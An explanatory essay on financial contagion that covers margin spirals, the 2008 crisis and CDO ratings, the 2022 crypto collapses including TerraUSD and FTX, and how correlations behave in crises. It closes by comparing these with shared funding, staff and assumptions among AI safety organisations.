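Brunnermeier and Pedersen use the term "loss spiral" for a fire sale that leads to more forced sales. The spiral gets worse if lenders respond to falling prices by raising margins. Suppose a trader with $1,000 buys $10,000 of assets at a 10% margin, and prices fall by 2%. The trader's own money shrinks to $800, which supports only $8,000 of assets, so the trader has to sell $1,800. If lenders raise the margin to 20%, the $800 supports only $4,000 of assets, and the trader has to sell $5,800. These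 sales make prices swing more, which gives lenders a reason to raise margins again, a cycle Brunnermeier and Pedersen call a margin spiral.

If lenders knew that prices had fallen only because some owners had to sell, they could safely accept a smaller margin, since the assets would be cheap and likely to recover. But they often can't tell a forced sale from bad news about the asset, so they raise margins. When share prices crashed in October 1987, the margin on one type of share-index contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000.

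The model also explains why trouble may arrive suddenly. While traders have plenty of capital, a small loss hardly affects the market. Once they have little to spare, another small loss can tip the market from low margins and easy trading to high margins and few buyers.

The spirals can spread to assets unrelated to the original loss because traders use the same capital for everything they trade. They put it where it earns the most per dollar of margin, and in the model this leads to a simple rule for every asset in which they are active:

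gap between price and underlying value = margin on the asset × cost of scarce capital

The cost of scarce capital is the same for all these assets, so when mortgage losses raise it, the gaps widen for all of them, especially those with high margins. As with LTCM and its imitators, the assets don't need to have anything in common except the traders who deal in them, but here the lenders' changing terms are part of the mechanism.

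Some of the evidence for this comes from quieter times. At the New York Stock Exchange, firms called specialists each made the market in a particular group of shares. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite research finding that liquidity moved together more closely among shares with the same specialist than among other shares, especially if the specialist had little capital. Traits of the companies themselves can hardly explain why the specialist's capital mattered. This research does not show how much of the 2008 collapse came from the spirals, since the prospect of a deep recession also made many assets worth less.

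The bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers on 15 September 2008 had effects far beyond housing. Lehman was an investment bank with large holdings of mortgages and commercial property, and it financed much of this with loans it had to renew every few days. Lenders lost confidence and stopped renewing the loans.

The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund with more than $60 billion, held $785 million of Lehman's debt, little more than 1% of its assets. Money market funds lend for short periods to companies and banks, and their investors expect to be able to withdraw every dollar they put in at any time. Within two days of Lehman's bankruptcy, the fund's investors asked for about $40 billion back. On 16 September the fund announced that its shares were worth 97 cents instead of a dollar.

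The investors had good reason to hurry, because those who left while the fund still paid a full dollar per share passed their part of the loss on to those who stayed. If $40 billion leaves at full price, a loss of just over 1% becomes more than 3% for the remaining investors. In the end, the investors recovered about 99 cents on the dollar.

That week investors withdrew around $300 billion from other funds of the same type, most of which had not suffered a comparable loss. Those funds had been major buyers of commercial paper, the short-term debt that companies use to pay for expenses such as wages and inventory. They now held cash for withdrawals instead, and companies with no connection to mortgages struggled to borrow for more than a few days. On 19 September the US Treasury offered to guarantee money market funds, and the withdrawals slowed.

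The Reserve Primary Fund's loss was contagion through a direct loan to Lehman. The withdrawals from other funds look more like guilt by similarity, but Lehman may not have caused all of them. Investors may also have been reacting to the troubles of AIG, an insurer that had promised to cover losses on CDOs and needed an emergency loan from the Federal Reserve on 16 September.

### How much blame belongs to the correlation model?

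A bad formula doesn't explain the whole crisis. Ospina and Uhlig also reject the related claim that wrong ratings on mortgage securities were a major cause. They find that the AAA ratings were only modestly too high, and that a small share of the securities accounted for most of the losses. Their evidence is strong for the original mortgage slices, but it doesn't show that the CDO ratings, where correlation mattered most, were sound.

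There is good evidence that a rating agency overrode its own model when rating CDOs. Griffin and Tang found that it adjusted the model's results in ways that were hard to justify, with the largest adjustments for CDOs that would otherwise have had small AAA slices. CDOs with larger adjustments later did worse. If the agency had followed its model and its published default standards, the slices it rated AAA would have averaged BBB. This evidence suggests that the agency's ratings were even more optimistic than its model, which was already too optimistic about correlation.

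The agencies had reason to give generous ratings, because the banks that sold the securities chose which agency to hire and paid for the rating. Structured products brought in 44% of Moody's revenue in 2006. According to a 2007 statement quoted in a Department of Justice document, Moody's had to "win business and maintain market share" while its reputation depended on the quality of its ratings. Moody's mostly left team managers to resolve this conflict. Witt had got approval to check whether Moody's assumptions about CDOs were consistent with those it used for the mortgage securities inside them, but a contract dispute kept him from buying the software he needed.

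Bad loans caused losses regardless of how correlated defaults were. Lenders had increasingly accepted borrowers who offered little proof of income, and some applications were fraudulent. Moody's based its CDO ratings on its own earlier ratings of the mortgage securities, without examining the underlying loans, so any fraud or carelessness it had missed the first time carried over into the CDO ratings. *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (Barnett-Hart, 2009), an undergraduate thesis with hand-collected data on 735 CDOs, attributes their poor results mainly to low-quality assets from 2006 and 2007.

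Analysts may instead have understood the shared exposure but thought a national fall in house prices very unlikely. The Fitch call fits this explanation, because the agency's staff could say what a fall would do to their ratings. In copula terms, their mistake would have been about how likely a very low M was, rather than how strongly the loans depended on it. These two errors would have been hard to tell apart because the data contained no national fall in house prices.

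Among the firms that lost the most, Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS had kept large amounts of the supposedly safest CDO slices, and AIG had insured others. The Commission concludes that these firms had believed their own models. Greed alone therefore can't explain their losses. Regulation also encouraged banks to hold such slices by requiring only half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade ones. The Commission's majority spread the blame widely. Its general conclusions, as summarised in Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*, include excessive borrowing and failures of regulation and risk management.

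The correlation assumption still seems to have been necessary for the CDO losses, though it was far from the only cause. Without assuming low correlations, the agencies could not have justified such large AAA slices, and fewer banks would have kept them with so little capital. Coval and colleagues suggest that raters account for uncertainty in the default rate and the correlation by using a range of values for each. They acknowledge that far fewer securities would then qualify for an AAA rating. If only one agency had adopted this method under the arrangements of 2006, it would probably have lost business to its rivals.

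## The 2022 crypto crash: a chain of lenders

Cryptocurrencies are digital tokens that people can trade without a bank. Their prices peaked in November 2021 and then collapsed, and five large crypto platforms filed for bankruptcy between July 2022 and January 2023. Loans connected most of the crypto firms that failed in 2022, just as lending to Lehman had caused the Reserve Primary Fund's losses in 2008. The failure of a token called TerraUSD in May helped ruin the hedge fund Three Arrows Capital, which then could not repay several lending platforms. The exchange FTX rescued one of these platforms and then failed itself in November.

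### The run on TerraUSD

TerraUSD was a stablecoin, a token designed to be worth $1. The issuers of most large stablecoins hold reserves of safe assets such as US government debt. TerraUSD depended instead on Luna, a second token issued by the same company, Terraform Labs. At any time, holders could exchange one TerraUSD for $1 worth of newly created Luna, or the reverse. If TerraUSD fell to 95 cents, a trader could buy one, exchange it for $1 of Luna, sell the Luna and keep 5 cents, less fees. These purchases would normally push the price of TerraUSD back towards $1.

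The difficulty was that every such exchange increased the supply of Luna:

new Luna created = TerraUSD exchanged ÷ price of one Luna

Exchanging a billion TerraUSD creates 20 million Luna when Luna's price is $50, but a billion Luna when the price is $1, which is more than the entire supply before the crash. Traders who sell the new Luna push its price down, so the next billion TerraUSD creates even more of it, and anyone who expects this has a reason to sell before others do.

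In *Anatomy of a Run*, Liu, Makarov and Schoar (2023) used blockchain records to reconstruct what happened. They point out that the spiral was not mathematically inevitable. If investors had treated every TerraUSD as a claim on Luna from the start, Luna's price would already have reflected the coming increase in supply. But online discussions suggest that many investors valued Luna as if TerraUSD did not exist.

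Most of the demand for TerraUSD came from Anchor, a savings scheme that paid 19.5% a year when comparable schemes paid 2–3%. Anchor's income from borrowers did not cover these interest payments, and by April 2022 the subsidy that made up the difference had reached $6 million a day. Anchor held about 12 billion of the 18.5 billion TerraUSD in existence.

On 7 May, two large accounts withdrew nearly 400 million TerraUSD from Anchor. The price slipped below $1, and other large holders, who could see the withdrawals on the public blockchain, withdrew too. Terraform and an affiliated foundation spent about $2.5 billion, mostly in bitcoin, to support the price. On the evening of 9 May, the total market value of Luna fell to that of the outstanding TerraUSD. Many holders concluded there was no longer enough value to redeem everyone, and TerraUSD dropped to 75 cents. Between 11 and 13 May, the supply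 of Luna rose from less than 1 billion to 5.89 trillion, and its price fell to about a ten-thousandth of a cent. By then TerraUSD was worth less than 20 cents.

TerraUSD had also lost its peg in May 2021, but recovered within days. Its supply was much smaller then, and the US securities regulator later alleged that a trading firm had secretly bought TerraUSD to restore the price. Investors seem to have taken the recovery as proof that the system was stable. In 2022, older accounts lost more than newer ones of similar size, perhaps because their owners remembered the 2021 recovery. Harald Uhlig, who modelled the crash, infers that most holders waited until a suspension of the exchange mechanism looked quite likely. Liu and colleagues estimate that accounts with less than $1,000 in Anchor lost 76% on average, compared with 26% for those with more than $10 million.

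### Three Arrows Capital and its lenders

Three Arrows Capital, a Singapore hedge fund, had been a lead investor when Terraform's foundation raised $1 billion by selling Luna. The fund lost heavily on TerraUSD and other investments, and failed in June. It had borrowed much of its money from crypto lending platforms. These platforms promised the public high interest on crypto deposits, typically 7–9% on stablecoins, and let customers withdraw at any time.

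The table uses figures from *A Retrospective on the Crypto Runs of 2022* (2023), a study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They used the platforms' bankruptcy filings to estimate withdrawals as a share of what each platform owed its customers when the run began.

| Platform | Lent to Three Arrows | Withdrawn, 9–20 May | Withdrawn, June | Withdrawn, November | Bankruptcy filing |
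|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | $75 million | 20% | 10% (9–12 June) | – | 13 July 2022 |
| Voyager | About $680 million | 14% | 39% (12 June–2 July) | – | 5 July 2022 |
| BlockFi | $1 billion | No daily data | No daily data | 12% | 28 November 2022 |
| Genesis | $2.4 billion | No daily data | No daily data | 21% | 19 January 2023 |

The gaps exist because the filings cover only the 90 days before each bankruptcy. BlockFi later reported losing $4.4 billion to withdrawals from January to May and another $3.3 billion from June to November.

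Celsius was the first to stop withdrawals, on 12 June. The Chicago Fed connects its June run with the collapse of Three Arrows, but Celsius's $75 million loan to Three Arrows was only about 1% of what it owed its customers. Celsius had put far more, about $935 million, into TerraUSD and Anchor. One of the first two accounts to withdraw from Anchor on 7 May allegedly belonged to Celsius, so it is unclear how much of this money it lost. Its managers had tested whether Celsius could pay out 20% of customers' money if crypto prices fell by 40–50%. When it no longer held enough cash and easily sold assets to pass, they switched to a milder test.

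Voyager was much more exposed to Three Arrows. It had lent the fund about a fifth of what it owed customers, without collateral. Voyager's June run started on the day Celsius stopped withdrawals, which suggests that customers saw the two companies as similar. The platforms had no deposit insurance, so their customers had the same reason to withdraw early as investors in the Reserve Primary Fund. At Celsius, owners of accounts worth over $1 million made 35% of the withdrawals in the June run.

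The two platforms that had lent Three Arrows the most survived the longest, because others rescued them. Genesis got a loan from its parent company, and BlockFi got an investment from FTX, which also acquired the right to buy it. Alameda Research, a trading firm closely tied to FTX, offered Voyager a credit line, but Voyager went bankrupt anyway. Supporting BlockFi and Voyager made FTX and Alameda look like the strongest firms in the industry, but it left BlockFi exposed to any trouble at either firm.

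### FTX and its own token

FTX was the third-largest crypto exchange. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had co-founded Alameda and was a major donor to effective altruist causes. FTX issued a token called FTT, which gave holders discounts on trading fees. FTX and Alameda kept about 80% of all FTT, and Alameda used FTT as collateral for loans.

An invented example shows why such collateral is weak. A firm creates 100 tokens, sells 20 to the public and keeps 80. The tokens trade at $10, so the firm's 80 look worth $800, and a lender gives it $400 against them. Then doubts about the firm cut the price to $4. The collateral is now worth $320, less than the loan, and the lender demands more collateral just when the firm finds it hardest to raise money. The lender can't get even $320 by selling the tokens, because the public has only ever bought 20, and selling 80 more would push the price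 down further.

A secured loan is a total loss only if the borrower defaults and the collateral becomes worthless, just as the senior claim on two loans is a total loss only if both default. When the collateral is the borrower's own token, the two tend to fail together. Luna had the same weakness as backing for TerraUSD, because doubts about Terraform reduced the value of both coins.

After TerraUSD failed, lenders began recalling their loans to Alameda. The recalls probably hurt Alameda more than its own deposits in Anchor, which were only about 311 million TerraUSD. According to the Wall Street Journal, Alameda's chief executive, Caroline Ellison, later told staff that the firm had used FTX customers' money to repay the loans.

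On 2 November, the news site CoinDesk reported that about $6 billion of Alameda's $14.6 billion in assets was in FTT. Four days later Changpeng Zhao, head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell all its remaining FTT. Ellison publicly offered to buy it at $22 a token, but on 8 November the price fell below that level and kept falling. FTX's international platform stopped withdrawals the same day. Binance provisionally agreed to buy FTX, then withdrew on 9 November after looking at FTX's accounts.

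FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, when FTT was worth less than $3. Since 6 November customers had withdrawn $7.8 billion, or 37% of what FTX owed them, almost all of it in two days. Bankman-Fried said that FTX had kept enough cash and easy-to-sell assets to cover 24 average days of withdrawals, but that this was only 80% of what customers took out on the worst day. By his figures, they withdrew about 30 times the usual amount that day.

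### Falling prices, loans and fraud

A general fall in crypto prices would have hurt all these firms even if they had never lent to each other. Oliver (2022) notes in *Year in a word*, a Financial Times article, that many people blame the fall in 2022 on the US Federal Reserve, which was raising interest rates. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2023) report in *Crypto shocks and retail losses*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, that crypto lost more than $1.8 trillion in value that year. About $450 billion of that disappeared in the turmoil after TerraUSD failed and $200 billion after FTX did, so nearly two-thirds of the loss came at other times. This split is rough, because other news also moved prices during the two crises, and the failures may have kept depressing prices for months.

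The effect of lending is easiest to see at Voyager, which would have faced a large loss when Three Arrows defaulted even if crypto prices had not moved. The damage outside the industry also fits this explanation. Cornelli and colleagues found at best a weak relationship across countries between the number of crypto users and the fall in local share prices during the two crises. But Silvergate and Signature, two American banks that specialised in serving crypto firms, were severely strained by withdrawals after FTX collapsed, and both closed in 2023.

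Fraud explains why FTX could not return its customers' money. An exchange that had kept their assets safe could have paid them out even if FTT had become worthless and Alameda had gone bankrupt. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023. In *FTX Collapse*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2022) attribute the failure to FTT, leverage and the diversion of funds, and argue that each made the damage from the others worse.

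The fraud at FTX cannot explain why TerraUSD failed in May or why Celsius and Voyager failed by July. Some of these firms also deceived people. Do Kwon, a founder of Terraform, and Alex Mashinsky, the founder of Celsius, later pleaded guilty to fraud. But an honest platform with the same business model could also have failed, because it would have promised withdrawals on demand while its money was tied up in loans it could not quickly recover.

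### Did coins move together more closely?

Measurements of correlation during the crash give conflicting results. In *Collective dynamics, diversification and optimal portfolio construction for cryptocurrencies*, James and Menzies (2023) used daily prices of 40 coins to calculate how much of the coins' total movement in each 90-day period a single common pattern could account for. If every pair of coins has the same positive correlation, this share equals the fraction under the root in the formula for equal bets, so a higher share means holding more coins gives less protection. The share rose in early 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and again in late 2022, around the collapse of FTX.

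Correlations between coins fell on FTX during its collapse. De Blasis, Galati and colleagues (2024), in *Information Flow in the FTX Bankruptcy*, examined minute-by-minute price changes for 195 coins. The correlation between bitcoin and ether, the two largest coins, dropped from 0.80 before the collapse to 0.40 during it. One likely reason is that FTX had blocked withdrawals, so traders could no longer keep prices in line by buying a coin on one exchange and selling it on another. On Binance, which stayed open, the average correlation among 199 coins rose, peaking on 8 November.

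Over a longer period, the crash looks even less like a simple jump in correlation. *Filtering amplitude dependence of correlation dynamics in complex systems* (Watorek, Bezbradica and colleagues, 2025) covers 140 coins on Binance from 2021 to 2024. Correlations were generally stronger before May 2022 than afterwards, and medium-sized price movements were more closely correlated than the largest ones.

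Investors also moved in different directions. *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (2026), a study of Austrian crypto firms, found that institutional clients both deposited and withdrew more bitcoin after TerraUSD failed, and found no consistent move into other stablecoins. Worldwide, the largest holders of bitcoin sold while small holders bought.

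Lower correlations did not protect people who had spread their money over many coins. When FTX collapsed, bitcoin, ether and other coins each fell by more than 20% within days. A correlation measured from minute to minute may not reflect such a fall, because it compares how prices move around their averages. Two coins can both lose a fifth of their value over several days and still have a measured correlation close to zero if their minute-to-minute movements are unrelated.

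## Do correlations change in a crisis, or only become visible?

Investors often say that all correlations go to one in a crisis, and events in 1998 seem to support a milder version. A Bank for International Settlements study followed 26 yield spreads (differences between the interest rates on different kinds of debt) in ten economies. The average correlation between their five-day changes rose from 0.11 in the first half of the year to 0.37 between mid-August and mid-September, while LTCM was collapsing, then fell to 0.12 after mid-October. Loretan and English, in *Evaluating “correlation breakdowns” during periods of market volatility*, cite these figures but doubt that they show markets becoming more closely connected for a few weeks. The measured correlation between two investments tends to rise when prices swing more widely, even if the link between them stays the same.

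### How a constant link can look stronger

Suppose the return on investment y has two parts, one that follows the return on investment x and one that is independent of it. While x hardly moves, most of y's movement comes from the independent part, so the two seem loosely related. When x swings widely, the part that follows x outweighs the rest and the correlation rises, although y responds to x exactly as before. If r is the correlation over the whole record and r_A is the correlation on a chosen set of days A, then

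r_A = r / √(r² + (1 − r²) × Var(x) / Var(x|A))

Var(x) is the variance of x over the whole record, and Var(x|A) is its variance on the chosen days.

To illustrate this, Loretan and English draw a large sample from a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.5 and a variance of 1 for each investment. They separate out the 5% of days on which x is at least 1.96 standard deviations above or below its mean. The variance of x on those days is about 5.6, so the formula gives a correlation of 0.5 / √(0.25 + 0.75/5.6), or 0.81. On the other 95% of days, the variance is 0.76 and the correlation is 0.45.

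The gap is wider if the record is split in half. With the same true correlation of 0.5, *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets* (Longin and Solnik, 2000) reports a correlation of 0.21 for the half with the smaller movements and 0.62 for the half with the larger ones. An analyst who saw only the quieter half would badly underestimate how closely the two investments are related.

Loretan and English tested the idea on daily returns from the 1990s. For the London and Frankfurt share indices, 31 of 34 quarterly correlations fell within the range that should contain 90% of them if the link never changed. Even the high correlations of late 1998 were roughly what the larger price swings would produce. British and German government bonds also fitted the formula fairly well. The dollar's exchange rates against the yen and the mark fitted less well, and in three quarters after the Mexican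 crisis of December 1994 they moved together more closely than it predicts. Central banks were intervening jointly in currency markets at the time, so the link itself may have changed for a while.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of the 1998 jump in correlations between yield spreads could come from larger swings alone. If the variance rose tenfold, a correlation of 0.11 in calm months would measure 0.33 even if the underlying link stayed the same, and a thirteenfold rise would bring it to 0.37. *Contagion, spillover and interdependence* (Rigobon, 2016), a review of research on how crises spread, describes tenfold increases in variance as common in such episodes. Larger swings could therefore explain most of the jump, though the calculation is only approximate because it uses an average over many pairs of spreads. They are less likely to explain the rise in LTCM's own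 correlations from 0.1 to 0.7, which would require a variance about 95 times as high.

### Contagion or interdependence?

Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, applied the same reasoning to three stock-market crashes. They defined "contagion" narrowly, as a significant increase in the correlation between two markets after a shock to one of them. They used "interdependence" for markets that are closely linked at all times and fall together. Contagion in the broader sense can still pass between interdependent parties, for example through a loan signed years earlier.

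Their method works backwards from the correlation measured during a crisis to the one that would have appeared in ordinary conditions:

corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(1 + d × (1 − measured correlation²))

Here d is the proportional increase in the variance of the market where the crisis began, so d = 5 means the variance is six times its usual level. The table shows how many other markets' correlations with that market rose significantly.

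| Crisis | Period of turmoil | Markets tested | Increases before correction | Increases after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1987 | 7 weeks | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Mexico, 1994 | 13 days | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| Hong Kong, 1997 | 1 month | 27 | 15 | 1 |

For example, the measured correlation between Hong Kong and the Netherlands was 0.35 over the full period and 0.74 during the turmoil, but the correction reduces the second figure to 0.40. Forbes and Rigobon repeated the tests with different dates, currencies and return intervals, and never found more than four increases after correction.

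But the lack of a significant increase is weak evidence that nothing changed, because the periods of turmoil were short. Hong Kong's average corrected correlation with the other markets rose from 0.22 to 0.32. Its correlation with France rose from 0.25 to 0.60, but the second figure was estimated from one month of data and had a standard error of 0.18, so the increase did not count as significant. In the Mexican test, most of the standard errors were above 0.4, so only a very large change could have been significant.

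The correction also rests on two strong assumptions. The shock must travel in one direction, with no feedback, and no unobserved shock can hit both markets. Forbes and Rigobon acknowledged this, but said preliminary work suggested that violations mattered little. In *'Some Contagion, some Interdependence'*, Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia (2005) argued that the finding of no contagion came from unrealistic restrictions on the size of country-specific shocks. For the Hong Kong crash, the usual tests detected contagion in only one of 17 countries. With what they considered plausible assumptions about Hong Kong's own shocks, they found it in at least five.

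An invented example shows why the origin of the turmoil matters. Global events and local events each contribute 1 to the variance of two stock markets, so the correlation between the markets is 0.5. In a crisis, the first market's total variance rises from 2 to 10. If global events cause the whole increase, the correlation rises to 0.9. If local events in the first market cause it, the correlation falls to 0.22. The formula predicts 0.79 in both cases. So if much of Hong Kong's turmoil was local, its correlations should have fallen, and even a steady correlation would suggest that the links had become stronger.

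Rigobon himself later called the distinction between contagion and interdependence "tenuous". Researchers tend to label the links in their model interdependence and anything the model leaves out contagion, so whether a link counts as contagion depends on the model. He compares measuring correlations to tracking an epidemic by counting fevers. A blood test would be better, but economists can rarely observe the equivalent of the virus, such as investors' beliefs or appetite for risk. He thinks most researchers agree on a narrower idea, "shift-contagion", in which shocks pass between markets more strongly in a crisis than at other times.

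There is evidence that the links between markets changed in the crisis of 2007–2009. *The Global Crisis and Equity Market Contagion* (Bekaert, Ehrmann and colleagues, 2014) studied 415 portfolios, each holding the shares of one industry in one country. The researchers estimated how strongly each portfolio responded to the American market, to financial firms worldwide and to its own country's market, and checked whether those responses changed once the crisis began. This method avoids mistaking larger price swings for stronger links.

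The earlier exposures explained a substantial part of what happened. Responses to the American market and global finance rose only slightly, but the average response to the home market rose by half. The same test showed no such increase in 1998 or when the technology-share bubble burst in 2000–2002.

Countries with high unemployment, large deficits or unstable politics suffered more from the change, while bank and trade links did not explain which countries suffered most. Bekaert and colleagues see this as support for the "wake-up call" hypothesis, in which a crisis in one place makes investors re-examine weaknesses they had ignored elsewhere. The weaknesses were there before the crisis, but their effect on share prices changed.

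### Why falls differ from rises

Larger swings raise the measured correlation equally for gains and losses, so they can't explain why markets are more closely correlated when they fall than when they rise. Longin and Solnik used this difference to look for something beyond the statistical effect. They paired the American stock market with those of Britain, France, Germany and Japan, using monthly returns from 1959 to 1996, and estimated correlations separately for large losses and large gains.

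The statistical effect reverses when a sample contains only gains or only losses. A sample with both large gains and large losses has a high correlation mainly because of the contrast between the two groups, which is absent among losses alone. For a joint bell curve with an overall correlation of 0.8, the correlation is 0.48 among returns at least one standard deviation from the mean in the same direction, and 0.14 among those at least four away. It approaches zero as losses get larger.

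The American and British markets followed the bell curve fairly closely when they rose, but not when they fell. The thresholds in the table are distances from each market's average monthly return.

| Threshold | Bell-curve prediction | Correlation among gains | Correlation among losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 5 points | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 10 points | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

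With thresholds chosen to balance bias against sample size, the correlation across the four pairs averaged 0.51 among large losses and 0.12 among large gains. The difference was statistically significant for every pair except the United States and Japan. Only 16 to 25 months in each country counted as large losses, so these estimates depend on few events. However, the October 1987 crash alone did not produce the result.

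The same thing happens within a single country. Ang and Chen, in *Asymmetric Correlations of Equity Portfolios*, compared groups of American shares with the American market, correcting for the selection of extreme returns. Their correlation when both fell was on average 11.6% higher than a joint bell curve implies, but was statistically indistinguishable from the bell-curve value when both rose. The asymmetry was significant even for oil companies and utilities, which investors often buy for safety. It was also greater for shares that normally respond little to the market than for those that respond strongly.

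Page and Panariello (2018), in *When Diversification Fails*, found a wider gap in data from January 1970 to June 2017. The correlation between American and foreign shares was 0.87 in the worst 1% of months for American shares and −0.17 in the best 1%. One per cent of the period is only about six months, so they steadied the estimates by also giving some weight to less extreme months. Real estate, corporate bonds and all seven hedge-fund styles they examined, including funds designed to be neutral to the market, were also more correlated with American shares in falls than in rises. Still, they consider it an exaggeration to say that all correlations go to one.

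A 1974 model by Robert Merton, who later became a partner in LTCM, can explain why corporate bonds become more correlated with shares in a crisis. A healthy company pays its bondholders a fixed amount however well its shares do. As the company gets closer to default, bondholders increasingly expect to receive whatever is left of the business instead, so their bonds start to behave like shares. The correlation does change in this case, but investors could have predicted the change from the bond contract.

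Other cases probably have more to do with how investors behave. In his dissertation, Ozsoy (2013) found no asymmetry in the growth of dividends, the payments companies make to shareholders, so the asymmetry in share prices is less likely to come from the companies' businesses. He also found that market volatility can explain why correlations are higher in recessions, but not why joint falls differ from joint rises. Forced selling would fit this evidence. Rising prices can also force short sellers to buy, but far more money goes into owning shares than into shorting them, so forced trades probably matter more when prices fall.

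### Assets and countries that escaped

Government bonds have often protected investors when shares fell. Page and Panariello found that American government bonds tended to rise when share prices fell sharply, as frightened investors bought them for safety. Shares gave weaker protection when bonds fell, because both could fall when the trouble started in the bond market. Higher inflation or interest rates can reduce the value of both. In the 1970s and 1980s their correlation was mostly positive, and in 2013 both fell when the Federal Reserve first suggested that it might reduce its support for the economy. They fell together again in 2022, when inflation was high and central banks were raising interest rates quickly.

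An asset that protects against one kind of crisis may add to the losses in another. The crypto crash doesn't fit a simple rule either, since correlations between coins rose on some measures and fell on others.

Some crises hardly spread. Rigobon points out that the currency collapses in Brazil in 1999, Turkey in 2000 and Argentina in 2002 seriously harmed only small countries with very close ties to the country in crisis, such as Uruguay in Argentina's case. A theory that explains why Russia's 1998 default spread widely should also explain why these collapses did not.

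### Looking for shared causes and building barriers

If the dependence was there all along, people can look for it before a crisis. Before 2008, a rating agency could have asked what a national fall in house prices would do to its AAA slices, and Fitch's staff did know the answer. Data that included some crises would also give roughly the right correlation, so the main mistake to avoid is using only calm years. By analogy, someone funding several AI safety projects could check whether the projects depend on the same donor or technical assumption before any of them fails.

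If failure spreads from one party to another, or links become stronger under stress, barriers between the parties can also help. Bekaert and colleagues found that government guarantees of bank debts and deposits, announced during the crisis, reduced the effect of American, global and domestic shocks on a country's shares. Governments probably introduced them where the trouble was worst, which should have made this benefit harder to detect. But the guarantees also moved risk from banks to governments, and the study ends in March 2009, too early to show any later harm from this. Barriers don't protect against a shared cause. Two research groups with separate bank accounts will still fail together if both rely on the same false assumption.

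Rigobon describes a theory of the 1997 Asian crisis in which Japanese banks lost money in one country and then cut their lending to others. Someone who compared only the borrowing countries' economies could have missed this connection, but a list of each country's lenders would have revealed it. Each country could then have borrowed from more lenders or kept larger reserves.

Whichever explanation is right, data from calm times are weak evidence of independence. Loretan and English warn that risk models often used short records. One large bank used the latest 264 trading days, and a popular method weighted recent data so heavily that its daily estimates effectively relied on 75 days. If those days were calm, the model would underestimate both the size of price swings and the correlations between them. Longer records can mislead too. Page and Panariello note that in data ending in February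 2008, mortgage-backed securities seemed to be one of the few assets that held up when shares fell. By the last quarter of that year, they were falling with everything else.

Many years without a joint failure are only weak evidence that projects have no common weakness if such failures are rare. Suppose a donor thinks a group of projects is equally likely to have no common weakness or to have one that makes them all fail in 5% of years. If joint failure is practically impossible without such a weakness, ten years without a joint failure should lower the donor's estimate of the probability that the weakness exists only from 50% to about 37%. Lowering it to 10% would take 43 years in total.

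## From investments to altruistic projects: when joint failure matters

The crises of 1998, 2008 and 2022 are evidence about markets and apply to AI safety only by analogy. The analogy is useful only if AI safety projects share something whose loss would hurt many of them at once, and if it matters whether they fail together or one by one. Some people in effective altruism doubt the second condition.

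### What AI safety projects share

Money is the easiest shared input to trace. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025, about 70% of the total for the funders in Manifund's digest. It expects Coefficient Giving to give about $1 billion in 2026, a little over half of a much larger total. These shares are rough because some grants pass through two funders and are counted twice. Funders with different names can also depend on the same donor. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money supports Coefficient Giving, is paying $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. He is also among the first funders of Lightcone Commons, a new platform for joint grantmaking.

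A count of funders doesn't show how much an organisation depends on each of them. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, suggests asking whether anyone else could become a grantee's main supporter if the largest one left. He thinks nobody could for many of Coefficient Giving's grantees. He gives no figures, and he acknowledges a conflict of interest because he advises major donors and runs a fund. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a large exposure to Coefficient Giving. Its *Support us* page lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, after $8.5 million in April 2025. FAR.AI has spread its funding more widely. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names three supporters that FAR.AI shares with much of the field, as well as a research centre and a fund backed by an AI industry body.

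Projects also draw on the same small pool of specialists. Lewars expects new foundations to poach senior grantmakers from existing ones, because so few people have the experience. He concedes that foundations staffed this way may not bring much variety of opinion.

Reputation and access to decision-makers are harder to measure. Gooen, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, says he has heard of several people who were refused AI policy jobs because of their history in the movement. The evidence is second-hand, but this would be a shared exposure that no list of grants would show.

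Damage can also spread from one organisation to another through their access to politicians. The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress for strict AI laws and held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years. Its executive director, Green-Lowe, warned in *Please Donate to CAIP* that closing it would make it harder for later advocates to get a hearing, though he was asking for donations and so had a reason to stress the harm. Goodwill can spread in the same way. In *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a former employee of the centre recalls that a congressman who came to its demonstration of AI risks later attended other AI safety events. The former employee also doubts that advocates compete with each other for politicians' time.

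Finally, projects can share an assumption about AI without sharing any money or people. Programmes that need ten years to produce results will all be too late if dangerous AI arrives in five. Projects can also depend on the same political strategy. Leicht argues in *The flood* that the AI safety movement is overcommitted to a single political bet because it has too few established organisations to make others.

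### Payroll as a margin call, deference as imitation

A margin call forces a fund to find cash by a fixed date, even if its investments look good in the long run. A charity faces similar pressure to meet payroll. Apart Research, which helps people start careers in AI safety research, once tried to raise $954,800 in 21 days to cover about a year of work. Nearly three-quarters of that was staff pay, according to the forum post *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*. An organisation with such a budget can't cut much without losing staff, along with their knowledge and contacts.

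The Center for AI Policy had 30 days to find money when Green-Lowe made his appeal. It didn't find enough, and now says on its website that it has stopped most of its work. The former employee gives several reasons, including hasty hiring, the early departure of two founding team members, and funders who set a very high bar for advocacy. The case shows that a missed payroll can end a project, but it is not an example of joint failure, because no shock hit other organisations at the same time.

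The main protection is runway, meaning how long an organisation can operate on the money it already has. Forethought, a research group, reported in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) that it had enough to last until mid-December 2026 on its basic budget. Like the three-year commitment LTCM had from its investors, a long runway gives managers time to wait out trouble, provided the money doesn't run out first.

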